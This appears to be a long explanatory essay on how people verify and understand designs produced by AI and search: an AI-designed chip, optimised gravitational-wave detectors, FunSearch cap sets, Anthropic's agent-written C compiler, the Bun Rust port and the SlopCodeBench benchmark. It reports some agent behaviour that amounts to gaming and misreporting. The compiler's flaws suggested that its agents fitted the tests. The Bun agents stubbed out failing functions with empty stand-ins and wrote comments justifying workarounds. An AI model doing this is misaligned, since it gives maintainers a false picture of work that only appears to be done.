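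凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that tests covered more than 95% of the code and of the listed functions in every block. The company also used formal verification and ran the design on real hardware, and it found no faults in the first version to reach the FPGA. Coverage records which lines and functions the tests exercised, so it can't establish that every result was right. The AI system also wrote the environment that tested its own design, so it could have built the same misreading of the specification into both.

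Other projects also use AI to design chips. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry survey, says AI is cutting chip development from 18–24 months to less than a year, and that OpenAI and Broadcom designed their Jalapeño chip in about nine months. Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) describes seven specialised agents that Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, plans to make generally available by the end of the year. In Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026), a startup claims that AI agents designed Frostbite, a new processor architecture. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor that executes instructions in order, and 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning.

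For a new design, engineers can write their own reference, usually a slow and simple program that does what the chip should do. They can also prove that each part meets a stated contract, which needs no reference design. Either way, they have to specify the intended behaviour correctly, and they have no older block to check for cases they forgot.

A new chip can serve as the reference for later versions. Architect Labs says that after any change to Redwood's specification, its system can regenerate, verify and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours, except for some long runs on the complete chip. An equivalence checker could then compare each block whose function had not changed with its previous version, but only if the system had kept the same blocks, with the same inputs and outputs.

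## Searching for a program that generates the design

Physicists searching for new kinds of experiment can't use an equivalence check, because they have no old design to compare with the new one. They can simulate a proposed experiment to see whether it works, but they usually also want to know why it works so that they can use the idea elsewhere. Some researchers therefore use the optimizer to search for a short program that generates designs, then read the program to try to learn the rule behind them.

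### Gravitational-wave detectors found by search

LIGO is an American observatory that detects gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. Each of its two detectors sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms set at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters how the light from the two arms recombines.

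In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that split a beam in two) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, far too many to optimise one by one. They instead simulated a template that contains many arrangements at once. The template is a square grid of cells. Each cell has four mirrors around either a beamsplitter or a device that routes light differently depending on which way the light is travelling. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so an optimizer can change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers, and a 5 × 5 grid has 463.

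Their program, Urania, improved about 1,000 candidates in parallel and deleted elements that had no effect on sensitivity. It scored each candidate at 100 frequencies and penalized excessive laser power. When the researchers used fewer frequencies, the search produced useless designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies tested.

The researchers compared new designs with Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO. They tuned more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each target, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, they had 59 designs that did, although they also give the number as 50.

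| Target | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range, 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes, 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae, 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers, 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

These are the gains at the best frequency. Averaged over the frequency range, the best supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager, and the best neutron-star design was 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the sensitivity can detect events 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many. All of these figures come from simulations, and the main comparison left out thermal noise.

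### Finding the parts afterwards

Caltech physicist Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "not comprehensible by people" (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). To simplify them, the researchers set each mirror to its highest or lowest transparency and kept that setting if the sensitivity hardly changed, much as Thompson had clamped cells in the tone circuit. They also removed unnecessary gaps between elements and used one mirror in place of several that only shifted the phase of the light.

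What remained had recognisable parts. One part turned the gravitational wave into an optical signal, and others amplified that signal or filtered out noise. Most of the designs the researchers examined used the same unusual L-shaped arrangement for this conversion, with lasers feeding the arms from the side. The supernova design also had a cavity with 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser beam to push. To check the effect of this push, the researchers simulated the detector again with infinitely heavy mirrors. The comparison showed that the pressure of the light made the signal about 1,000 times stronger while adding only a little noise.

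Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. According to Quanta Magazine, it took months to understand one that circulates light through an extra three-kilometre loop. The team concluded that it probably reduced quantum noise with a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that such insights would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. When a journal published the work in 2025, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light said in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of the tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

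Simplifying the neutron-star design also halved its sensitivity. The simplified designs with short cavities had unacceptable thermal noise, so the researchers raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

### One program for many sizes

Mario Krenn's group had the same difficulty in quantum optics, where its software designs tabletop experiments with entangled photons. Scientific American traces this work to late 2013, when the group spent weeks at blackboards failing to find a setup for one three-photon state. Automatic search could find setups, but the physicists then had to figure out why the setups worked. This often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all", Krenn said in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026).

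Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues tried to avoid this work in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024). They trained a small language model on synthetic examples to write Python code for experiments. A physicist gives the model the first three members of a family of quantum states, with four, six and eight particles. The model must write one program that produces a correct setup for each size.

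The GHZ states, a well-known family, show what such a program can look like. In a GHZ state, measuring the photons gives either all x or all y, where x and y might be two directions of polarisation. The experiment uses crystals, each of which can emit a pair of matching photons towards two detectors, and it counts only the runs in which every detector receives exactly one photon. A few lines are enough to place the crystals:

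```python
def ghz(n):                  # n detectors in a ring, n even
    for i in range(0, n, 2):
        crystal(i, i + 1, "x")
        crystal(i + 1, (i + 2) % n, "y")
```

With four detectors, A, B, C and D, this puts x crystals between A and B and between C and D, and y crystals between B and C and between D and A. If the A–B crystal fires, B already has its photon, so C's must come from the C–D crystal, and the result is xxxx. If the D–A crystal fires instead, B and C must share a pair, and the result is yyyy. The setup gives no way to tell which crystals fired, so the photons are in a superposition of the two results.

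The same argument works for any even number of detectors, because the first choice forces every other choice around the ring. A reader can therefore prove from the code that the rule always holds, whereas a simulation can only check one size at a time. The ring is easy to understand, yet nobody could divide it into modules, because no crystal has a function of its own. Without the A–B crystal, for example, xxxx is impossible and the superposition disappears.

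Arlt and colleagues tried 20 families and simulated the best program for each at the three given sizes and the next two.

| Result | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct at all five sizes | 6 |
| Correct at the three given sizes, then wrong | 6 |
| Correct at the first two sizes only | 4 |
| Correct at the first size only | 4 |

The larger sizes test whether the program contains the intended rule. Three examples never completely determine a pattern. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number is double the last, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one. Six programs fitted everything the model was given but then departed from the intended pattern. Every program that was right at the fourth size was also right at the fifth, which is good evidence of a general rule but not proof.

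Physicists already knew construction rules for four of the six successful families, including GHZ. The rules for the other two were new. One produces states in which no two neighbouring spins both point up. This pattern occurs in experiments with highly excited atoms, but nobody had known how to build it from photons at every size. The other produces the states of a standard model of magnetism, the Majumdar–Ghosh model. In *Meta-design*, Gragera Garcés (2026) reports that nobody has yet built either in a laboratory. She adds that for one family with a known solution, the model found a rule that uses a completely different strategy.

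### What mathematicians learned from FunSearch

In 2023, Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to mathematics with FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to look for large cap sets. These are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors have a sum whose entries are all multiples of 3. For example, (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) add up to (3,3), so they can't all belong to the same cap set.

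One simple rule is to take every vector that contains no 2. Three entries chosen from 0 and 1 add up to 0 or 3 only if they are all equal, so three of these vectors can add up to zero only if they are identical. The rule gives a cap set of 2ⁿ vectors for any length n, or 256 when n is 8. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors of length 8, larger than any known before for that length.

People wrote most of the program, including a fixed procedure that went through the vectors in order of priority and added each one that didn't break the rule. FunSearch changed only the function that set the priorities. It repeatedly prompted a language model with two earlier versions of that function to write another, and scored the result by the size of the cap set. It generated about a million versions and favoured shorter programs as well as higher scores when selecting which to include in the prompt.

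Nobody had to understand the winning function to trust the result. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector brings the total to zero, so a computer can verify the set by checking 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. The researchers read the code to learn from it. They simplified it by hand into an explicit construction and noticed strong similarities to the Hill cap, the best possible cap set for vectors of length six.

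Reading the code helped even more on a related problem. The largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know C. The rule of leaving out every 2 shows that C is at least 2, and the best published lower bound was 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by finding a better recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers then noticed that its program treated the positions in a vector in a highly symmetric way, which would have been hard to see from a list of vectors, so they searched only for symmetric recipes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how this smaller search quickly produced much better recipes and the largest improvement in the lower bound in 20 years.

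Mathematicians have since had similar success with permutations, the orderings of n items. They were looking for large hypercubes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of squares and cubes, inside a network of permutations. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve supplied a Python program, which the mathematicians then had to "decompile" into something with human meaning. The result was a natural construction of hypercubes whose dimension grows like n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

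A program that solves one case need not contain a general rule. According to *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), FunSearch programs trained on fixed cases tend not to generalise well. In the paper's own experiments with permutations, however, FunSearch produced programs within half an hour that worked for many values of n, even after training on only one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that newer language models may have seen the record-breaking cap-set program during training, which is a problem for anyone repeating the original experiment.

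### Is a program easier to understand?

Decompiling the permutation program took several days, about as long as Krenn's group often spent on a single experimental design. A program may therefore save its first reader little time, but the work of understanding it covers every size, while an explanation of one setup may not apply to the next.

The cap-set program was hard to read partly because the evolved function doesn't directly specify which vectors belong to the set. Whether the procedure adds a vector depends on all the vectors it has already added, so even a reader who fully understands the function may be unable to predict the result.

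A short program can generate a design without explaining it. For example, a few lines of code could try every possible set of vectors and print the largest cap set. Given unlimited time, this program would find the best design for any n, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what the best designs have in common.

Search can also leave useless parts in a program. For one family of states, every setup in Arlt and colleagues' results contained crystals that contributed nothing to the state, like the redundant rotations in the tree that encoded NASA's evolved antenna. Preferring short programs discourages this, but it also steers the search away from good designs that need a long description.

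Most possible designs have no short program. The largest of the Princeton group's pixel grids allows 2⁶²⁵ patterns, but there are fewer than 2⁶⁰⁰ programs shorter than 600 bits, or about 75 characters, so at most one pattern in 33 million can have a program that short. This proportion may not hold among the good patterns, which are rare and may be unusually regular. *AI Finds A Way* notes that it was unclear in advance whether the best known cap sets had brief descriptions, but they turned out to. Researchers can only find out whether a design has a short program by searching for one, and a failed search is hard to interpret. Arlt and colleagues could not tell whether their eight least successful families were too complex for the model or had no general rule with the photons and crystals available.

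The method also needs a set of related problems for the rule to cover. Photon states and cap sets come in a series of sizes, but Thompson's circuit performed one task on one chip. A program that generated only that circuit could list its 1,800 bits without using any rule.

Where a general program exists, a reviewer can judge it once instead of judging each design, but any mistake in it will affect many designs. The six programs that went wrong at the fourth size would have passed a review that ran them only at the three sizes given to the model. Unless a reviewer can prove the rule from the code, as with the GHZ ring, they still have to simulate each new setup before anyone builds it.

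## Two large programs written by AI agents: a C compiler and Bun

Mathematicians needed several days to decompile one short generating program. Coding agents now write programs that nobody has time to read in full, so their maintainers depend much more on knowing where the parts are.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, produced two large programs written almost entirely by AI agents. One is a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. The other is a new version of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, which added about a million lines. The agents didn't have to invent an architecture for either program. The compiler follows a layout that human compiler writers settled on decades ago, and the new Bun copies the old one file by file.

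### The compiler and its stages

A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in Rust, another language. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor.

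No agent was in charge. Each had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, so a second agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose another. After finishing a task, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' and removed its file.

The compiler works in stages, each of which passes its result to the next. For the line `return 2 * 3 + x;` the results would look roughly like this:

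| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Lexer | The separate symbols `return`, `2`, `*`, `3`, `+`, `x` and `;` |
| Parser | A tree that adds x to the product of 2 and 3 |
| Lowering | `t1 = 2 * 3`, then `t2 = t1 + x`, then `return t2` |
| Optimisation passes | `t2 = x + 6`, then `return t2` |
| Code generator | Assembly instructions that add 6 to x |
| Assembler and linker | A file that the processor can run |

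The simple language in the middle rows is the intermediate representation. Carlini asked for one in which each name receives a value only once, which makes it easy for an optimisation pass to find where a value came from. He gave no detail on how to build it. The intermediate representation is the most important interface in the compiler, because the early stages only have to produce it and the code generators only have to translate it. The project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists 15 optimisation passes and four target architectures.

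Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, describes the code as surprisingly well organised, based on a few hours' reading. The compiler has 351 files in 32 directories, and each directory has its own README, averaging 560 lines.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, thinks this layout came from the training data. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he notes that the first major commit contained the basic architecture, and that the intermediate representation has features any LLVM developer would recognise. In his view, Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC, the other leading open-source C compiler, into Rust. Shape of Code searched for some of the compiler's comments in existing code and found no matches, so the agents may have reproduced the structure without copying the text. Waldek Hebisch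 (2026), in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler*, offers a simpler explanation, that there are only a few sensible ways to organise a compiler at the top level.

### Mixing two compilers to find a fault

Early on, the agents had hundreds of separate tests, and each could pick a different failing one. But compiling Linux was a single large test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

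Carlini got around this by using GCC as a trusted reference. Compilers translate C one file at a time, and compilers for the same processor follow shared conventions for how functions in different files pass values to each other, so a program can mix files from different compilers. Carlini's test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. This let agents work on different bugs in different files.

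If one file among 1,000 is faulty, repeated halving finds it in about ten builds. But some pairs of files failed together even though each worked on its own. Carlini doesn't give an example, but here is a made-up one. A function in file A passes an 8-bit number in a 32-bit register and leaves junk in the other 24 bits, while the function in file B that receives the number relies on those bits being zero. Suppose GCC clears the extra bits when it passes a number and ignores them when it receives one. Then either file works if GCC compiled the other, and the kernel fails only when Claude's compiler compiled both.

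Halving can miss such a pair, because both halves pass if each contains one of the two files. Carlini used delta debugging, which can keep one half in place while it searches the other. For 1,000 files this takes about 20 builds, whereas testing every pair would take 499,500. He could search this way only because C already divides programs into files with known conventions between them. Thompson could not do the same with the tone circuit, because he could clamp a cell but not swap in a trusted one.

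### Flaws that fit the tests

Lattner called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The digest *The Claude C compiler* (2026) quotes his list of several flaws, which he thought suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build general-purpose parts.

One flaw was in the last stages, where the code generators were simple and poorly divided, and an optimiser that ran after them worked on assembly text. The compiler had already turned each instruction into a line of characters, so the optimiser had to reconstruct information that an earlier stage had held. Lattner also thought the parser recovered badly from errors in the user's program and handled some unusual cases wrongly.

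Lattner was most concerned about header files, which declare the standard functions that C programs use. The compiler appeared to have built-in copies of the declarations its tests needed, and not to read the system's headers. He took this as a sign that it would not work well on programs outside its tests. However, the README lists Linux's system headers among the compiler's dependencies, so either he was mistaken or the agents changed this later.

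Shape of Code found that the compiler also accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures, and suggested that the model learned mostly from code that compiles. Most of the tests Carlini describes would have missed this problem, since they check that valid programs build and run.

The compiler contains code for common subexpression elimination, an optimisation that calculates a repeated expression once and reuses the result. But in a few tests, the machine code showed no sign of it. Anyone who judged the compiler from its file names and design documents would have assumed the optimisation worked. According to the README, nobody has validated the code and the documentation may be false.

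Carlini found that the agents often wrote new versions of functions that already existed. He assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the design as a Rust developer would. Near the end, new features began to break old ones frequently, so he added an automatic check to stop commits that broke existing code. The compiler still had limitations. For example, even its optimised output ran less efficiently than GCC's unoptimised output. When he tried to remove these limitations, new features and fixes still often broke something else. If the stages had been as independent as the directories suggest, an agent changing one of them should have broken the others less often. Other researchers have since measured this kind of decay under repeated change.

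### Two hundred thousand random programs

John Regehr, whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, tested Lattner's doubt about generality. The tools generate random C programs and look for miscompilations, cases where the compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. An earlier trial had found 14 miscompilations in 101 programs from one tool and 5 in 101 from the other.

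Regehr (2026) reduced each failing program he found to a few lines and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the compiler bug it exposed. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 programs from each tool found no more miscompilations. This suggests that the compiler's architecture can handle C in general, though Regehr had thought it quite possible that it was too specialised to the original tests. The tools generate programs that use only part of C, and he expects more bugs in the rest.

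The layout also failed to keep the handling of integer width and sign in one place. Going by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs involved one or the other, and they were scattered across the lowering stage, several optimisation passes and a code generator. One pass replaced some divisions with a faster method that is valid only for signed 32-bit numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647, but it also used this method on unsigned numbers, which can be twice as large. In two other bugs, the lowering stage called a function that could return the type the compiler used to store a value instead of the value's type in C.

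The compiler has one module for each step, like the first of Parnas's two indexing programs, and almost every step depends on C's integer rules. A misunderstanding of those rules can therefore appear in many files, and a reviewer who checks one step thoroughly learns little about the others.

Codex's fixes were better than Regehr expected, but he did not read the code to check them. "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler", he wrote, using the term for code that people accept from an AI without reading it. His confidence came from the random tests and comparison with established compilers.

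### Porting Bun file by file

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and also installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. Jarred Sumner started writing it in 2021 in the language Zig. Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025.

Many of Bun's bugs came from memory management. In Zig, the programmer has to release each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. Releasing it too early or twice can crash the program or corrupt its data, and forgetting to release it makes the program use more and more memory. Bun also had to work alongside a JavaScript engine that releases its own memory automatically. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after its release, and inserts the clean-up steps itself.

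Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Agents, mostly running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did it in 11 days for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner's main rule was that the Rust should look mechanically translated from the Zig, with tidying left for later. Each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file with the same job. In his example, a function keeps the same branches in the same order, and the comments are identical. A maintainer who knew where the old Bun handled a task could therefore open the matching Rust file and compare the two, even though no one on the team had written the Rust.

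Two documents supported the rule. One listed the Rust equivalent of each common pattern in the Zig code. The other recorded how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to last. The Zig code didn't specify these lifetimes, so agents worked them out by tracing how each field was used, and two other agents reviewed each answer.

Sumner tried the process on three files before he started the rest. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections before anything was committed. The reviewing agents did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the translated code called a library to close a pipe, then immediately released the pipe's memory. The library finishes closing pipes slightly later, so it would have used the memory after it was released and then released it again. The code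 compiled without errors, but a reviewing agent caught the problem.

When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions rather than fixing the code himself. At one point they were substituting empty stand-ins for functions that did not compile, and writing long comments to explain their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

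### Breaking the cycles

The new language required one large structural change. Zig had compiled all of Bun as a single unit, in which any file could use any other. Sumner wanted to speed up builds by splitting the Rust version into about 100 crates, units that Rust compiles separately. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between crates.

Suppose the bundler uses the part that finds files, which uses the part that prints errors, which uses the bundler. Rust has to compile a crate's dependencies before the crate itself, so it can't compile these three as separate crates. A programmer can break the circle by moving the code that the error printer needs from the bundler into a fourth crate that the others can depend on.

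Sumner had tried to remove such cycles before the port began, but many remained. One group of agents decided where the code in each cycle should go, and another group moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents fixed crate by crate.

These crates are the clearest boundaries in the new Bun that the old one lacked. If an agent later makes two crates depend on each other, the program won't compile, whereas the old Bun's Zig files could depend on each other.

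### A million checks and 19 regressions

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and the Rust version. On Linux there are 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests. A few days before the merge, he had said there was a very high chance that all the code would be thrown out (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*).

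The merge added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Sumner read a large amount of the Rust side by side with the Zig and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He judged the review process and a sample of its results because he did not have time to review the whole program.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. An assertion, for example, is a check that stops the program if something that should be true is false. One line in the hot-reloading code had the form

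```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)
```

which adds a file to a list and checks the result. In Zig, this runs in every version of the program. The agents translated it with a Rust assertion that disappears completely from the version users receive, and so the file was never added. Debug versions worked. Comparing the two programs line by line is a poor way to find this kind of mistake, since the lines match.

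Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent wrote 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

### Unsafe blocks

Rust's compiler can't check code written in C or C++, and about a fifth of Bun is C++. When Rust code has to call a C or C++ function, or follow a raw memory address, the programmer puts that operation in a block marked `unsafe`. The compiler permits a few operations there that it can't verify, and the programmer must make sure they are valid.

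In July, the word `unsafe` appeared about 13,000 times in Bun, and the blocks it marked covered around 27,000 of 780,000 lines. More than three-quarters of the blocks were one line long. Zig had no such marker, so anyone looking for a memory bug in the old Bun had to suspect all of the code, whereas in the new version they can search for `unsafe`.

However, a mistake inside an unsafe block can cause trouble far away from it. Here is a made-up function that returns the first item in a list:

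```rust
fn first(v: &Vec<u8>) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *v.as_ptr() }
}
```

It never checks whether the list has a first item, so when the list is empty, it reads memory outside the list. Nothing in its interface indicates this danger, and the code that calls it contains no `unsafe` that would alert a reader.

Within days of the merge, a user reported a real case in Bun. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes how ordinary code could create an object called a PathString from a block of bytes, release the bytes, and then try to read them through the PathString. An unsafe block inside PathString returned a reference to the released memory. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to mark the function that creates a PathString as unsafe too. Every caller would then have to write `unsafe` and take responsibility for keeping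 the bytes in memory.

The report relied on Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects errors such as the use of released memory (Rust's *Miri* lists several others). Miri can find an error only if a test runs the faulty code in a way that triggers it. Sumner says Bun's automatic checks now run Miri on a growing part of the code. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of changes in the week of the merge, lists 36 security issues that the team patched but doesn't separate those the port introduced from those it inherited.

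A count of unsafe lines therefore understates how much code a reviewer has to read, because checking an unsafe block also requires checking the surrounding code that is supposed to keep its assumptions true.

### Critics, and use since the merge

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to the release of what he called a million lines of unreviewed code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why anyone should trust the test suite to catch mistakes in the Rust when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig. (Kelley is not a neutral observer. Bun had been giving Zig's foundation $60,000 a year, and he was glad to see it go.)

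Every line got two reviews, both by copies of Claude, so whether the code counts as unreviewed depends on whether those reviews count. Kelley is partly right about the tests. They compare the new Bun with the old one only where someone had thought to write a test, and they missed 19 regressions. But the team didn't rely on the tests alone to find memory bugs, because Rust's compiler now rules out many of them outside the unsafe blocks. The two sides also disagree about whether the team ran random tests on Bun's functions before the port. Sumner writes that his team ran them around the clock, while Kelley says the team had told him it ran none.

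Others doubted that the work was finished. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's bot in late July and noted that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. He argued that the $165,000 figure left out everything since the merge. By mid-August, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in total in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*.

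The first stable release of Bun in Rust came out on 20 August. By then Claude Code had been running on the port for two months, and Sumner reported that hardly anyone had noticed. Prisma, an outside company, had launched a public test version of its hosting service on the port. Prisma (2026) tested the Zig and Rust versions with a program that repeatedly reads the same stored file. Memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads under the Zig version and kept growing until the system stopped the program. It stayed below about 120 megabytes for 4,096 reads under the Rust version. The Rust version also no longer had a fault that left database connections stuck after a pause.

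Some of the improvements came from changes other than the new language. The team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5% and attributes the drop to changes in memory allocation and garbage collection. Kelley similarly objects that the team could have stayed with Zig and still done much of the work that made the program files smaller.

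### How far the inherited structure went

The compiler's familiar layout let experts who had never seen it find their way around within hours and identify which stage had a weakness. The layout helped them much less in judging whether a stage worked. They had to run the compiler to discover that one optimisation did nothing, and finding the integer bugs required testing it with random programs.

Bun's structure was most useful to people who already knew the Zig version. Prisma's engineers, who had patched the old Bun, found the new one easier to contribute to. But copying the old version faithfully also preserved its faults. Kelley had long criticised the Zig code for "hacks on top of hacks" and for misusing assertions, and the hot-reloading bug came from an assertion with a side effect.

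As changes build up, the new Rust files will also match the old Zig files less closely, so knowing the old files will help maintainers less. Sumner intends to rewrite the translated code in more natural Rust, and Prisma says that people need to do this in pieces small enough to reason about. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", and reports that Bun's bot made 15,800 commits in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner.

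Memory ownership was the main part of the design that the agents could not copy, because it was not written down in the Zig code. They had to infer how long each piece of memory should last, and PathString is an example of how that can go wrong. The file-by-file rule helped little here, because reviewers had no stated answer in the Zig file to check the agents' choice against.

An entirely new program has no older version to copy, and it may not resemble anything common in the training data. Lattner saw nothing novel in the C compiler, and he notes that "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". An agent may not use a familiar layout even when one is available, as Lyu and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Sol's single-file programs. A team that wants boundaries in a new program has to choose them itself and make the agents keep to them, as one team at OpenAI did by enforcing layers.

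## How AI-written code changes when agents keep extending it

An agent with no existing layout to copy chooses a structure that suits the first request, and later requests may not fit that structure.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured what happens next. They gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into between three and eight stages, or checkpoints, for a total of 196. At every checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and has to extend the program it wrote for the previous one. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality code produced in large amounts.)

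### Leaving the structure to the agent

Many benchmarks start from an existing human project or tell the agent which functions to write, so people have already made the main design decisions. Orlanski and colleagues specify only what a user would see, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to divide the program into files and functions.

The tests run the program from outside, and the agent never sees them, because they could hint at a design. Each checkpoint begins a new conversation, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading the code.

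One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Find exact text and regular expressions (text patterns with wildcards) in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Find patterns in the structure of the code.
4. Select code by further rules, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

The third checkpoint introduces patterns such as `$X == $X`, which must match any expression compared with itself, such as `total == total` but not `total == count`. The expression may contain brackets nested to any depth, which ordinary regular expressions can't match, so the program now needs to parse each language. An agent that built the whole tool around regular expressions must either redesign it or add a second search system.

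The second and fifth checkpoints test whether the agent hid each language behind a common interface, the kind of design decision Parnas wrote about. An agent that did so can add a language by adding a module, while one that wrote rules for Python throughout its search code has to find and change them all. By the fifth checkpoint, one agent had put most of its program's decisions into a single 117-line function, with a branch for each kind of rule.

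### A score for concentrated complexity

Orlanski and colleagues start from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus its number of branches (points such as an `if` or a loop, where the program can go one of two ways). They combine this number with the function's length to get its mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root makes length count for less than branching, so a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Structural erosion is then the share of the program's mass in its most complicated functions:

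erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12. Erosion is 200/248, or about 0.81.

If the agent splits the large function into four, each with a complexity of 5 or 6, no function is above 10 and erosion drops to zero. This improves the code if each new function does a job that a reader can grasp from its name. But the agent could also cut the function at arbitrary points and pass the same dozen variables from one piece to the next. Erosion would still be zero, but the code would still have all 19 branches, and a reader would have to follow the four pieces in order.

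A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

### Results over successive checkpoints

No agent got through all the checkpoints of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make the agent fail all the later checkpoints. GPT 5.5 passed all of a checkpoint's new tests 28.1% of the time, and the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, 66.8% of the time.

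| Model | Passed every test | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
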